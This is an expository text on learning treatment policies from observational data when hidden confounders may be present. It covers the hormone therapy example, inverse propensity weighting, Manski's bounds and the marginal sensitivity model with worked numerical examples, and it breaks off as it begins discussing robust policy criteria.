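# Learning policies from observational data when confounders may be hidden: sensitivity analysis and partial identification

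## Why confounded data do not reveal a policy's value

A policy is a rule that assigns a treatment or other action to each person based on recorded features such as age or blood pressure. Policy learning is the task of choosing a good rule from data. Often the only available data are observational, meaning they record what doctors, firms or agencies did in the ordinary course of their work and what happened afterwards. Because the treatments were not assigned at random, a factor missing from the records may have influenced both who got the treatment and how they fared. Such a factor, called a hidden confounder, can make a harmful rule look beneficial. Statisticians deal with this problem in two related ways. In sensitivity analysis, they estimate how much a conclusion would change if hidden confounding of a given strength were present. In partial identification, they work out the full range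 of answers consistent with the data and a stated set of assumptions.

### Hormone therapy and heart disease

The standard cautionary example is hormone therapy after menopause, which millions of American women took in the 1990s, partly in the hope of preventing heart disease. Observational research had suggested that it reduced coronary heart disease by 40–50%, according to *Combined postmenopausal hormone therapy and cardiovascular disease* (Prentice, Langer and colleagues, 2005). The Women's Health Initiative, a US research programme that enrolled 161,809 women between 1993 and 1998, ran a randomized trial of the therapy and an observational study alongside it.

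The trial's investigators randomly assigned 16,608 women to a combined estrogen and progestin pill or to a placebo. *Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women* (Writing Group for the Women's Health Initiative Investigators, 2002) reported 37 coronary events per 10,000 person-years on hormones and 30 on placebo. The hazard ratio (the ratio of the two event rates) was 1.29, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.02–1.63. Correcting for repeated looks at the data widens the interval to 0.85–1.97, so the trial is better evidence against a large benefit than for any particular amount of harm.

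The trial ended early, after an average follow-up of 5.2 years. Kallus and Zhou, in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Learning Under Unobserved Confounding*, attribute this to the rise in heart disease. But according to the Writing Group, the trial stopped because breast cancer had crossed its monitoring limit and an index of overall risks and benefits indicated net harm, while the excess in heart disease was still within its limit.

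The operations researchers Kallus and Zhou describe hidden factors that others had proposed to explain why the observational studies found the opposite. Women who chose hormone therapy may also have exercised more and kept to heart-healthy diets, habits that lower the risk of heart disease whether or not a woman takes hormones. Epidemiologists call this healthy-user bias. Confounding by indication can instead make a drug look less effective than it is, because doctors prescribe it to patients with worse symptoms.

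Hidden habits may explain less of the gap than this account suggests. In the programme's observational study, a third of the 53,054 women that Prentice and colleagues analysed were already taking the combined therapy at enrolment. The hazard ratios tended to fall with time since starting, and the observational estimates relied heavily on long-term users, whereas the trial mostly covered the early years of use. After Prentice and colleagues controlled for time since starting and for recorded confounders, the estimates from the two sources were rather similar, though some difference remained for stroke. In *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008) similarly concluded from a different cohort, the Nurses' Health Study, that time since menopause and length of follow-up could largely explain the discrepancy. They compared women who started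 the therapy with women who did not, as a trial would, and found a hazard ratio of 1.42 for the first two years and 0.96 over the whole follow-up, both with intervals that included 1. Medical advice has also changed. In February 2026 the US drug regulator, the FDA (2026), approved labels for six hormone products that removed cardiovascular risk from the most prominent warning.

The episode is therefore weaker evidence about hidden confounders in particular than its fame suggests, but it is still good evidence that a large and repeated observational finding can mislead the people who act on it. An analyst who learned a policy from the records of hormone users in 1995 would probably have recommended the therapy for prevention, and could not have told from those records how much of the apparent benefit came from unrecorded habits. Kallus and Zhou mention a commercial parallel, in which a randomized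 trial at eBay showed that the apparent effect of search advertising was spurious. The earlier observational analyses had not accounted for customers' intent to buy and their loyalty.

### Potential outcomes, policies and propensities

This section uses the setup from *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018), except that higher outcomes are better here, whereas the paper counts outcomes as losses.

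For each person, $X$ is the recorded features, $T$ the treatment received (1 for treatment, 0 for none) and $Y$ the outcome. Each person has two *potential outcomes*: $Y(1)$, the outcome with treatment, and $Y(0)$, the outcome without it. The records contain only the outcome under the treatment received, so $Y = Y(T)$. This equation also depends on one person's treatment not affecting another's outcome, which would be a poor assumption for vaccines.

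A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(t \mid x)$ of treatment $t$ for a person with features $x$. Its *policy value* is the average outcome if everyone received treatment as the policy prescribes:

$$V(\pi) = E\big[\pi(1\mid X)\,Y(1) + \pi(0\mid X)\,Y(0)\big].$$

Two different probabilities describe past practice. The *nominal propensity*, $\tilde e_t(x) = P(T=t \mid X=x)$, is the probability of treatment $t$ given the recorded features, and an analyst can estimate it with an ordinary classifier such as logistic regression. The *true propensity*, $e_t(x,u) = P(T=t \mid X=x, U=u)$, also takes account of the hidden confounder $U$. Nobody can estimate it from the data, because the data contain no $u$. (Kallus and Zhou put the potential outcome $Y(t)$ itself in the place of $u$. A hidden factor does damage only through what it reveals about that outcome, so this loses nothing.)

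Learning a policy from past records usually rests on two conditions. One is *overlap*, which means that every treatment the new policy might give had some chance of being given in the past to people with the same recorded features. An analyst can look for failures of overlap by checking whether some kinds of people never received a treatment. The data contain nothing on how those people respond to the missing treatment. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) includes a simple remedy for outcomes with known limits, which is to substitute the lowest and then the highest possible outcome and report the resulting interval for the policy's value.

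*Unconfoundedness* is the condition that, among people with the same recorded features, treatment is independent of the potential outcomes. The true and nominal propensities are then equal. Randomization guarantees this, at least when participants take the treatment they are assigned. No test can confirm it in observational data, because the test would need the outcomes people would have had under the treatment they did not get. Richer records make the condition more plausible. Insurance claims omit most of what a doctor notices about how ill a patient is, and electronic medical records include more of it. But Kallus and Zhou doubt that even electronic medical records ever satisfy unconfoundedness fully.

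### Inverse propensity weighting and the step that fails

Past practice gave some kinds of patient a treatment more often than others, so a plain average over the treated describes the wrong population. Inverse propensity weighting corrects for this. From $n$ records, the estimated value of a policy is

$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(T_i\mid X_i)}{\tilde e_{T_i}(X_i)}\; Y_i .$$

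If only one in ten patients of some kind received the treatment, each of those treated patients stands in for ten.

Is the estimate right on average? Take a single treatment $t$ and the people with features $x$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
E\!\left[\frac{\mathbf 1\{T=t\}\,Y}{\tilde e_t(x)} \,\middle|\, X=x\right]
&= \frac{P(T=t\mid X=x)\; E[Y(t)\mid T=t,\,X=x]}{\tilde e_t(x)} \\
&= E[Y(t)\mid T=t,\,X=x] \\
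&= E[Y(t)\mid X=x].
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line uses the fact that the observed outcome for people who received $t$ is $Y(t)$. In the second, the probability in the numerator cancels with the nominal propensity in the denominator, because the two are equal by definition. The third line replaces the average among people who received $t$ with the average among everyone with features $x$, which requires unconfoundedness. If unconfoundedness holds, multiplying by $\pi(t\mid x)$, summing over treatments and averaging over $X$ gives $V(\pi)$.

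Now suppose a hidden confounder $U$ exists, and that treatment would be independent of the potential outcomes if $U$ were on record. The weighted average then equals

$$E\!\left[\frac{e_t(x,U)}{\tilde e_t(x)}\,Y(t)\,\middle|\,X=x\right] = E[Y(t)\mid X=x] + \frac{\operatorname{Cov}\big(e_t(x,U),\,Y(t)\mid X=x\big)}{\tilde e_t(x)} .$$

The extra term is the bias. It is positive when past practice tended to give $t$ to people who would do well on it, and negative when it tended to give $t$ to people who would do badly. The bias does not shrink as $n$ grows. Switching to another estimator does not remove it either, because a regression of outcomes on features among the treated also estimates $E[Y(t)\mid T=t, X=x]$ and needs the same third line.

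### One group of patients, two explanations

To illustrate the bias, suppose doctors treated half of 1,000 patients whose records look identical. Of the treated patients, 70% recovered, compared with 50% of the untreated. Both nominal propensities are 0.5, so inverse propensity weighting gives each patient a weight of 2 and estimates a recovery rate of 0.70 if everyone is treated and 0.50 if nobody is. The naive estimate of the treatment effect is therefore +0.20.

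Suppose, though, that half of the patients were fit and half were frail. The doctors could tell which were which and preferred to treat the fit ones, but fitness was not in the records.

| Hidden type | Patients treated | Of these, recovered | Patients untreated | Of these, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit (500) | 400 | 320 (80%) | 100 | 90 (90%) |
| Frail (500) | 100 | 30 (30%) | 400 | 160 (40%) |
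| All (1,000) | 500 | 350 (70%) | 500 | 250 (50%) |

If fitness is the only hidden confounder, treatment lowers the chance of recovery by ten percentage points for fit and frail patients alike. The recovery rate would be 0.55 if everyone were treated and 0.65 if nobody were, so the true effect is −0.10. An analyst who knew the true propensities could correct for the confounding by weighting treated fit patients by 1/0.8 and treated frail patients by 1/0.2, which gives (320 × 1.25 + 30 × 5)/1,000 = 0.55. But the analyst has only the bottom row, which would be the same whether treatment raised recovery by 0.20 with no confounding or lowered it by 0.10 with the confounding in the table.

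Simulations show the same failure in policies learned from data. *Partial Identification Learning with Categorical Treatments for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) simulated datasets of 12,000 records each and increased the influence of a hidden variable. At the strongest setting, the agreement rate used to score the learned rules fell to about 57% for a tree-based outcome regression and around 70% for both a neural-network version and a method built on inverse probability weighting. The weighting method comes from causal inference, but that made little difference because all three methods assume that the records contain every confounder.

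### What the data allow with no assumption about confounding

In 1990 the economist Charles Manski worked out how much can be learned about a treatment effect when the analyst refuses to assume anything about who got the treatment. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) sets out the derivation for a yes-or-no outcome. Split the recovery rate under universal treatment into the part that comes from patients who did receive treatment and the part that comes from those who did not:

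$$P(Y(1)=1) = \underbrace{0.7 \times 0.5}_{\text{treated: seen}} + \underbrace{q_1 \times 0.5}_{\text{untreated: never seen}} .$$

Here $q_1$ is the share of untreated patients who would have recovered had they received treatment. The records do not determine $q_1$, but it must lie between 0 and 1, so the recovery rate under universal treatment lies between 0.35 and 0.85. If nobody is treated, the recovery rate is $0.5 \times 0.5 + q_0 \times 0.5$, where $q_0$ is the share of treated patients who would have recovered without treatment. This rate lies between 0.25 and 0.75.

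The effect is lowest when one is at its worst and the other at its best (0.35 − 0.75 = −0.40), and highest in the reverse case (0.85 − 0.25 = +0.60). Both extremes can hold at once because $q_1$ and $q_0$ concern different patients. The interval [−0.40, +0.60] is therefore *sharp*, meaning that the data and the assumptions do not justify a narrower one. With several groups of patients, the same arithmetic applies within each group. *Optimizing Patient Placement in Normal Care Units* (2026) uses it to bound the effect of hospital placement given each patient's recorded features.

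Whatever the data, an interval of this kind has width 1 and contains zero, which *Bell's Inequality, Causal Bounds, and Quantum Bayesian Computation* (2026) states as a theorem for outcomes between 0 and 1. The width is 1 because the unseen part of $Y(1)$ is weighted by the untreated share, the unseen part of $Y(0)$ is weighted by the treated share, and the two shares add up to 1. The interval contains zero because any data set is consistent with the treatment having no effect on anyone, in which case each patient's missing outcome equals the recorded one. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) concludes that without further assumptions one can never be sure that the treatment has any effect.

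Collecting more records of the same kind does not change the interval. With 1,000 patients, a conventional 95% confidence interval for the naive effect runs from about 0.14 to 0.26. With a million, it runs from about 0.198 to 0.202. The extra records give more precise estimates of the 0.7, the 0.5 and the share treated, but no information about $q_1$ or $q_0$. If the table above is correct, the analyst becomes more certain of an effect of +0.20 when the true effect is −0.10. *Multiple Regression Analysis of Unmeasured Confounding* (2025) describes a confidence interval as reflecting unmeasured individuals and a confounding interval as reflecting unmeasured attributes.

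### Between no confounding and anything at all

Economists call a quantity partially identified when the data and assumptions determine only a range for it, however large the sample. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, describes an approach that grew out of Manski's research. The analyst first finds the set of values compatible with the data alone, then adds assumptions step by step and reports how much each one shrinks the set. The aim is to show readers which part of the conclusion came from the data and which from the assumptions, though the analysis may also yield a single number. Sensitivity analysis, as Molinari presents it, instead starts with a model whose assumptions are strong enough to yield a single number, then relaxes the more doubtful ones.

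Suppose an analyst in the running example assumes that the treatment never prevents a recovery that would have happened without it. The range for the effect then shrinks from [−0.40, +0.60] to [0, +0.60]. This narrowing comes entirely from the assumption. For a drug with side effects, the assumption also presupposes the answer to the question at hand, and it is false in the world described by the table.

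A decision-maker still needs some assumption. Suppose the baseline policy is to treat nobody. Under Manski's bounds, treating everyone in the group might lower the recovery rate by as much as 0.40. When the outcome is yes-or-no, the lower bound on the gain is never above zero, so no data set could guarantee a gain. Anyone who required such a guarantee would always keep the baseline, even if the treatment works. Kallus and Zhou call Manski's policies based on such bounds highly conservative and object that they ignore what the records show about how patients came to be treated. Assuming unconfoundedness has the opposite fault, because it gives a single estimate of +0.20 that one unrecorded fact about the patients can overturn.

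The methods in the rest of this subject take a middle position and assume that hidden confounders exist but have limited influence. For example, the marginal sensitivity model assumes that knowing the hidden confounder changes the odds of treatment by at most a factor of Λ. In the table, the odds of treatment were four to one for the fit patients and one to one for the whole group, so a limit of Λ = 4 allows the situation in the table. A weaker hidden confounder could also reverse the sign.

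## The marginal sensitivity model and the bounds it gives

The idea of limiting how strong a hidden confounder can be, rather than assuming there is none, dates from the 1950s dispute over smoking. Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya (2017), in *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap*, recount how the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested in 1958 that a genetic predisposition might explain why smokers got more lung cancer. A year later, Jerome Cornfield and colleagues calculated that, if smoking did no harm, the predisposition would have to be nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. That seemed unlikely, which strengthened the case against smoking even though nobody had ruled out a hidden confounder.

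Cornfield asked how strong a confounder would have to be to overturn a given conclusion. Analysts usually use the marginal sensitivity model in reverse, assuming a maximum strength for the confounder and working out which effects are still possible.

### The assumption

In 2006 the statistician Tan, in *A Distributional Approach for Causal Inference Using Propensity Scores*, proposed the limit of a factor Λ on how far a hidden confounder can shift the odds of treatment, meaning the probability of getting the treatment divided by the probability of not getting it. In symbols:

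$$\frac{1}{\Lambda} \;\le\; \frac{e_t(x,u)\,/\,\big(1-e_t(x,u)\big)}{\tilde e_t(x)\,/\,\big(1-\tilde e_t(x)\big)} \;\le\; \Lambda \qquad \text{for all } x \text{ and } u.$$

With Λ = 1 the true and nominal propensities are equal, so there is no hidden confounding. With Λ = 2 an unrecorded fact about a patient could double the odds or halve them. Since the model compares each patient with the group average, two patients with identical records can differ from each other by a factor of Λ², which is 16 for the running example's Λ of 4. (An older model by Paul Rosenbaum limits the difference between two such patients directly.)

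The model does not require the analyst to say how many factors $U$ contains. The probability of treatment can depend on $U$ through any function that respects the limit. $U$ can relate to the outcome in any way, and may even determine it completely. Tan wrote the model with $Y(t)$ in place of $U$, as Kallus and Zhou do. The two versions are equivalent, as Tan (2022) later proved for the mean outcome under a single treatment in *Model-assisted sensitivity analysis for treatment effects under unmeasured confounding*. The version with $U$ is more practical because it is easier to judge a value of Λ with particular factors in mind, such as frailty or income.

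The assumption is stricter than it looks because the limit applies to every person. Suppose doctors never give a drug to patients with a certain allergy, and the records don't include the allergy. Those patients' true odds of receiving the drug are zero, which violates the assumption for any finite Λ, however rare the allergy is.

### The range of each weight

An analyst who knew the hidden confounder would weight each outcome by $1/e_t(x,u)$. The limit on the odds confines this weight even when $u$ is unknown. Since $1/e = 1 + (1-e)/e$, the weight is one plus the inverse of the odds, and the inverse odds lie within a factor Λ of their nominal value, $1/\tilde e_t(x) - 1$. Therefore

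$$1+\frac{1}{\Lambda}\left(\frac{1}{\tilde e_t(x)}-1\right)\;\le\;\frac{1}{e_t(x,u)}\;\le\;1+\Lambda\left(\frac{1}{\tilde e_t(x)}-1\right).$$

If half of a group received the treatment and Λ = 2, the true propensity lies between 1/3 and 2/3. The weight, which would be 2 without hidden confounding, lies between 1.5 and 3.

The leading 1 in the weight counts the treated person, and Λ changes only the rest, which represents similar people who did not get the treatment. The range of possible weights is therefore widest for rare treatments. At Λ = 2, the weight can be anywhere from 5.5 to 19 when one person in ten received the treatment, but only from about 1.06 to 1.22 when nine in ten did. In *A Convex Framework for Confounding Robust Inference*, Ishikawa, He and Kanamori (2024) write the same limits for policy evaluation as lower and upper bounds on the true propensity.

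### Searching the range for the worst average

Zhao and colleagues turned these ranges into an interval that a computer can find quickly. For one treatment, take the people who received it and let each weight $w_i$ move freely within its range. The ends of the interval are the lowest and highest values of the normalized weighted average

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i Y_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Dividing by the total weight keeps the result between the smallest and largest observed outcomes. Without the division, extreme weights could add up to far more or far less than the number of people in the data, and the estimated recovery rate could exceed 100%.

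Giving a person more weight pulls the average towards that person's outcome. To make the average as low as possible, the analyst gives the largest allowed weight to everyone whose outcome is below the final average and the smallest to everyone above it. The analyst therefore only has to find one threshold, instead of trying every combination of weights. A program sorts the outcomes, tries the threshold at each position in the list and keeps the lowest average, so a thousand treated people require about a thousand candidates. To bound a treatment effect, the program does this separately for the treated and the untreated and subtracts the results.

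The ends of the interval are also subject to sampling error. Zhao and colleagues account for it with a bootstrap, drawing many new samples from the data with replacement. For each sample, they estimate the nominal propensities again and recompute both ends of the interval. The 2.5th percentile of the lower ends and the 97.5th percentile of the upper ends then form a 95% interval. This takes little longer than an ordinary bootstrap. If the nominal propensities come from a logistic regression, Λ also has to cover any error in that regression. Zhao and colleagues consider this desirable but concede that it may make Λ harder to choose.

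In the running example with Λ = 2, the average is lowest when the 150 treated patients who did not recover have weight 3 and the 350 who recovered have weight 1.5. The recovery rate if everyone were treated is then 525/975, or about 0.54. Swapping the weights gives the highest rate, 1,050/1,275, or about 0.82. The same steps for the untreated give a range from 0.33 to 0.67, so the effect lies between −0.13 and +0.49.

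### Weights that cannot be the true ones

This interval contains every possible effect, but also some impossible ones. The weights that give 0.54 add up to 975, but they should add up to 1,000 because the 500 treated patients represent all 1,000 patients. The true weights in the table do (400 × 1.25 + 100 × 5 = 1,000). If the weights must total 1,000, the patients who did not recover can account for at most 450, so those who recovered must account for at least 550. The lowest possible recovery rate is therefore 0.55. By the same reasoning, the highest is 0.775 rather than 0.82.

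When the records contain features, the weights have to add up correctly within every group of people who share them. Put formally, the true weights balance every function $h$ of the recorded features:

$$E\!\left[\frac{\mathbf 1\{T=t\}}{e_t(X,U)}\,h(X)\right]=E[h(X)].$$

This holds because, among people with given $X$ and $U$, a share $e_t(X,U)$ received treatment $t$, which cancels the denominator. So the weighted average age of the treated must match the average age of the whole population, and the same is true for age squared or any other function of age. If a feature is continuous, there are infinitely many such constraints. Tan pointed them out in the 2006 paper but imposed only finitely many, accepting wider bounds.

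The odds limit by itself can allow propensities that the recorded data rule out, as Dorn and Guo (2021) show with a simple example in *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing*. A recorded feature $X$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ². Half of the people at every value of $X$ received the treatment, and their outcomes are normal with mean $X$ and variance 1. With Λ = 2, the odds limit allows a true propensity of 1/3 for everyone with negative $X$ and 2/3 for everyone else. But then two-thirds of the people with positive $X$ would have received the treatment, when in the data only half did.

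The sharp bounds on the mean outcome under treatment are about ±0.27 whatever the value of σ. The interval of Zhao and colleagues extends, in large samples, to at least ±0.27√(σ² + 1), which is about ±0.85 at σ = 3 and grows without limit as σ increases. Their interval is wider because its lower bound gives the largest weights to the lowest outcomes in the whole population, which mostly belong to people with low $X$. This shifts the distribution of $X$, which a hidden confounder cannot do because $X$ is observed. Hidden confounding can only involve the variation in outcomes among people with the same $X$, which has a standard deviation of 1.

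Dorn and Guo warn that an analyst who uses bounds that are not sharp may attribute uncertainty to hidden confounding when it comes from a loose calculation. In the running example, the looser interval first includes zero at Λ ≈ 1.53, and the sharp one at Λ ≈ 1.67. At Λ = 1.6, an analyst using the looser interval would wrongly report that the data do not determine the sign of the effect. Ishikawa and colleagues make the same criticism of worst-case policy values calculated with relaxed constraints.

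### One quantile in place of infinitely many constraints

Dorn and Guo proved that a single constraint gives the same bound as all of the infinitely many constraints together, so the bound can be computed without imposing each one. For the lower bound, this constraint is that the weights balance $q(X)$, where $q(x)$ is the quantile at level $1/(1+\Lambda)$ of the outcomes of people with features $x$ who received the treatment. At Λ = 2, a third of those outcomes lie below $q(x)$.

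The argument is short. Write $W$ for the weight. If the weights balance $q(X)$, then

$$E\big[\mathbf 1\{T=t\}\,W\,Y\big]=E[q(X)]+E\big[\mathbf 1\{T=t\}\,W\,(Y-q(X))\big].$$

The data determine $E[q(X)]$, so the analyst can lower the total only through the term with $Y-q(X)$. That term is smallest when $W$ takes its largest allowed value for outcomes below $q(X)$ and its smallest for outcomes above. Now write the weight as $W = 1+(1/\tilde e_t(x)-1)\lambda$, so that λ is Λ below the quantile and 1/Λ above it. Among treated people with features $x$, the average of λ is

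$$\frac{1}{1+\Lambda}\cdot\Lambda+\frac{\Lambda}{1+\Lambda}\cdot\frac{1}{\Lambda}=1,$$

which makes the average weight exactly $1/\tilde e_t(x)$. The weights therefore add up correctly at every $x$, and so they balance every function of the features, although the analyst asked for only one. Imposing the remaining constraints cannot change the answer. The upper bound works in the same way with the quantile at level $\Lambda/(1+\Lambda)$.

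In practice, the analyst has to estimate the quantile. In large samples, a poor estimate makes the interval too wide but never too narrow, because the true worst-case weights balance every function of the features, including a badly estimated quantile, so they remain in the set being searched.

In small samples, intervals can fall short of their nominal coverage. Dorn and Guo simulated 1,000 datasets of 500 records each and computed intervals with a nominal coverage of 90%. In the setting that suited a linear quantile model, intervals based on that model covered the true range about 85% of the time. A version that estimated the quantiles with random forests reached 95.5%, and the older, wider interval covered the range every time. Some of the older interval's excess width therefore happens to protect against undercoverage in small samples.

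### The worst case in closed form

The threshold also gives a formula that requires no search over weights. Dorn, Guo and Kallus (2021), in *Doubly-Valid/Doubly-Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Inference with Unmeasured Confounding*, derive it for the highest possible mean, and the formula below is the symmetric version for the lowest.

Take people with features $x$ and a treatment $t$. The records contain the outcomes of those who received $t$. What is missing is the distribution of $Y(t)$ among those who did not. Bayes' rule connects the two densities:

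$$\frac{f(y\mid T\neq t,\,x)}{f(y\mid T=t,\,x)}=\frac{\tilde e_t(x)}{1-\tilde e_t(x)}\cdot\frac{P(T\neq t\mid Y(t)=y,\,x)}{P(T=t\mid Y(t)=y,\,x)} .$$

The right-hand side is the nominal odds of treatment divided by the odds for people whose potential outcome is $y$. The probability of treatment for those people is an average of true propensities that all satisfy the limit, so the ratio lies between 1/Λ and Λ. Any given potential outcome is therefore between 1/Λ and Λ times as common among untreated people as among treated people.

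The floor allows the analyst to split the missing distribution into two parts:

$$f(y\mid T\neq t,\,x)=\frac{1}{\Lambda}\,f(y\mid T=t,\,x)+\Big(1-\frac{1}{\Lambda}\Big)\,g(y).$$

A share 1/Λ of the people who missed the treatment copies the observed distribution. The others follow some distribution $g$ about which the data reveal only a ceiling. For the whole to stay below Λ times the observed density, $g$ can be at most

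$$\frac{\Lambda-1/\Lambda}{1-1/\Lambda}=\Lambda+1$$

times the observed density. To make the mean as low as possible, put $g$ on the lowest observed outcomes and fill it up to the ceiling. It then covers exactly the lowest $1/(1+\Lambda)$ share of them. Let $\mu_t(x)$ be the observed mean among people who received $t$, and $C_t(x)$ the mean of the lowest $1/(1+\Lambda)$ share of their outcomes. The worst mean outcome under $t$ for those who did not receive it is

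$$\frac{\mu_t(x)}{\Lambda}+\Big(1-\frac{1}{\Lambda}\Big)\,C_t(x).$$

Risk managers in finance use a tail average like $C$ under the name conditional value at risk, and Dorn and colleagues take the solution from that literature. Adding back the people who did receive the treatment gives the worst mean for the whole group:

$$m_t^-(x)=\tilde e_t(x)\,\mu_t(x)+\big(1-\tilde e_t(x)\big)\left[\frac{\mu_t(x)}{\Lambda}+\Big(1-\frac{1}{\Lambda}\Big)C_t(x)\right].$$

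For the best case, $C$ becomes the mean of the highest $1/(1+\Lambda)$ share.

### The running example again

At Λ = 2, the worst-case formula uses the mean outcome of the lowest third of treated patients. Thirty per cent of the treated did not recover, so the lowest third consists of those patients and a few who did, and its mean is 0.033/0.333 = 0.1. In the worst case, the untreated would have recovered under treatment at a rate of 0.7/2 + 0.1/2 = 0.40. The rate for the whole group is then 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.55, which matches the figure from adding up the weights. The best case uses the highest third, all of whom recovered, so the untreated would have recovered at a rate of 0.35 + 0.5 = 0.85, and the rate for the whole group is 0.775.

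If nobody gets treatment, the group's recovery rate lies between 0.375 and 0.625. As with Manski's bounds, the lower bound on the effect is the lowest recovery rate with treatment minus the highest rate without it, or 0.55 − 0.625 = −0.075. The upper bound is the highest rate with treatment minus the lowest rate without it, or 0.775 − 0.375 = +0.40.

Subtracting in this way gives sharp bounds only if both extremes can occur in the same population. Dorn and Guo proved that they can under the marginal sensitivity model. For Rosenbaum's model, the known proof needs an additional symmetry assumption.

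| Λ | Recovery with everyone treated | Recovery with nobody treated | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.50 | +0.20 |
| 1.5 | 0.625 to 0.75 | 0.417 to 0.583 | +0.04 to +0.33 |
| 5/3 | 0.60 to 0.76 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0 to +0.36 |
| 2 | 0.55 to 0.775 | 0.375 to 0.625 | −0.075 to +0.40 |
| 4 | 0.44 to 0.81 | 0.31 to 0.69 | −0.25 to +0.50 |
| No limit | 0.35 to 0.85 | 0.25 to 0.75 | −0.40 to +0.60 |

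At Λ = 1 the tail average drops out of the formula, which then gives the naive estimate of +0.20. As Λ grows, the copied share 1/Λ shrinks towards zero, and $C$ averages over a smaller and smaller tail until it equals the lowest outcome. For a yes-or-no outcome the lowest value is zero, and in the limit the bounds are Manski's interval from −0.40 to +0.60.

The sign of the effect becomes uncertain at Λ = 5/3, the critical value for the conclusion that treatment helps. The hidden confounder in the example, fitness, has a strength of 4, far above that value. The true effect is −0.10, less harmful than the worst possible effect of −0.25 at Λ = 4, because fitness predicts recovery only loosely. The bound allows for a confounder that changes the odds of treatment by the same factor but tracks recovery as closely as the limit permits.

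### From groups to a policy

The worst-case value of a policy is an average of the group bounds, weighted by how often the policy gives each treatment:

$$V^-(\pi)=E\Big[\sum_t \pi(t\mid X)\,m_t^-(X)\Big].$$

In *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025) state this result for any finite number of treatments. They write Γ for the limit and count outcomes as losses, so their worst case is an upper bound. In the running example at Λ = 2, the worst-case value is 0.55 for treating everyone, 0.375 for treating nobody and 0.4625 for tossing a coin for each patient.

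Tan's 2006 paper illustrates the averaging with an invented dataset on whether drinking alcohol causes headaches. It covers 200,000 men, half with high incomes and half with low. Among high earners, 80% drink, and 65% of those drinkers get headaches. Among low earners, 40% drink, and 75% of those drinkers get headaches. Without hidden confounding, 70% of the men would get headaches if all of them drank.

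With Λ = 1.5, the lowest possible headache rate among high-earning non-drinkers, had they drunk, is 0.475. The rate for all high earners would then be at least 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.475 = 0.615. The corresponding figures for low earners are 0.625 and 0.675. The two income groups are equally large, so the lower bound for the population if everyone drank is 0.645, or 64.5%. Tan obtained the same bound in 2006 by linear programming, because a few constraints are enough when there is a single yes-or-no feature. The highest possible rate if nobody drank is 66.9%. Drinking might therefore cause no headaches, although the estimate that adjusts only for income is an increase of almost 12 percentage points.

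### What makes the bounds narrow

Two datasets with the same estimated effect can differ greatly in how much hidden confounding they withstand. Dorn and Guo work this out for outcomes that are normally distributed around a mean that depends on the features and the treatment, with a spread σ(X) that depends on the features. The sharp interval for the average effect is then the ordinary estimate plus or minus

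$$\Big(\Lambda-\frac{1}{\Lambda}\Big)\,\phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}\!\Big(\frac{\Lambda}{1+\Lambda}\Big)\right)E[\sigma(X)],$$

where φ and Φ are the density and distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The margin comes to about 0.32 times the average spread at Λ = 1.5, 0.55 times at Λ = 2 and 0.85 times at Λ = 3. Recording a feature that predicts the outcome well therefore narrows the bounds even if the feature had no influence on who got the treatment.

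Tan's 2022 paper reaches a similar conclusion without assuming normal outcomes. Its lower bound on a mean outcome is the usual inverse-propensity estimate minus a penalty. The penalty is proportional to the error of a regression that predicts the relevant quantile from the features, so better predictions make it smaller.

If every treated patient in some group recovered, $\mu$ and $C$ are both 1, and the formula implies that all the untreated patients would also have recovered if treated, for any finite Λ. This is because the model assumes that no untreated patient would have had an outcome under treatment that no treated patient with the same features had. Tan acknowledges that this assumption may fail in reality. A narrow bound deserves some suspicion when all the treated patients in a group had the same outcome, particularly if the group is small.

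A small amount of hidden confounding can be enough to unsettle a finding from real data. Tan (2006) analysed the records of 5,735 critically ill patients, of whom 2,184 underwent right heart catheterization, in which doctors thread a tube into the heart to monitor it. Many doctors believed that the procedure helped, but after adjustment for 75 recorded features, the estimated 30-day survival was 64.0% with it and 69.2% without it.

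At Λ = 1.2, survival lies between 60.8% and 66.9% with catheterization and between 67.2% and 70.9% without. The procedure still looks harmful, but the gap of 0.3 percentage points between the ranges is smaller than the sampling error. At Λ = 1.5, the ranges overlap widely, at 56.7% to 70.0% with the procedure and 64.6% to 72.9% without. Tan suggests that doctors may have chosen the procedure more often for patients who were sicker than their records showed, which could explain the apparent harm. These bounds use only some of the balancing constraints, so the sharp bounds could be narrower, and the apparent harm might persist at a somewhat larger Λ than these bounds imply.

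## Which worst case a robust policy should guard against

In the running example at Λ = 2, the ranges for the recovery rate with treatment (0.55 to 0.775) and without it (0.375 to 0.625) overlap, so the data and the assumed limit do not settle which policy is better. Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, calls this a decision under ambiguity, in which no action dominates every other. The decision-maker must then choose whether the policy should guard against a low recovery rate, a worse result than the current rule gives, or a large shortfall from what the best policy would have achieved.

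When even unlimited data could leave the sign of an effect open, none of these aims can be rejected for leading to plainly inferior rules. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023) show this for normally distributed data in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*. A rule is inferior in this sense if another rule does at least as well in every possible situation and better in some. This test can eliminate many rules when enough data would reveal the sign, but otherwise it eliminates none, not even a coin toss that ignores the data.

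### Three criteria

Let $P$ be any population that matches the records and respects the limit Λ, and let $V_P(\pi)$ be the value of policy π in that population. The simplest criterion is the highest *worst-case value*:

$$\max_\pi\,\min_P\; V_P(\pi).$$

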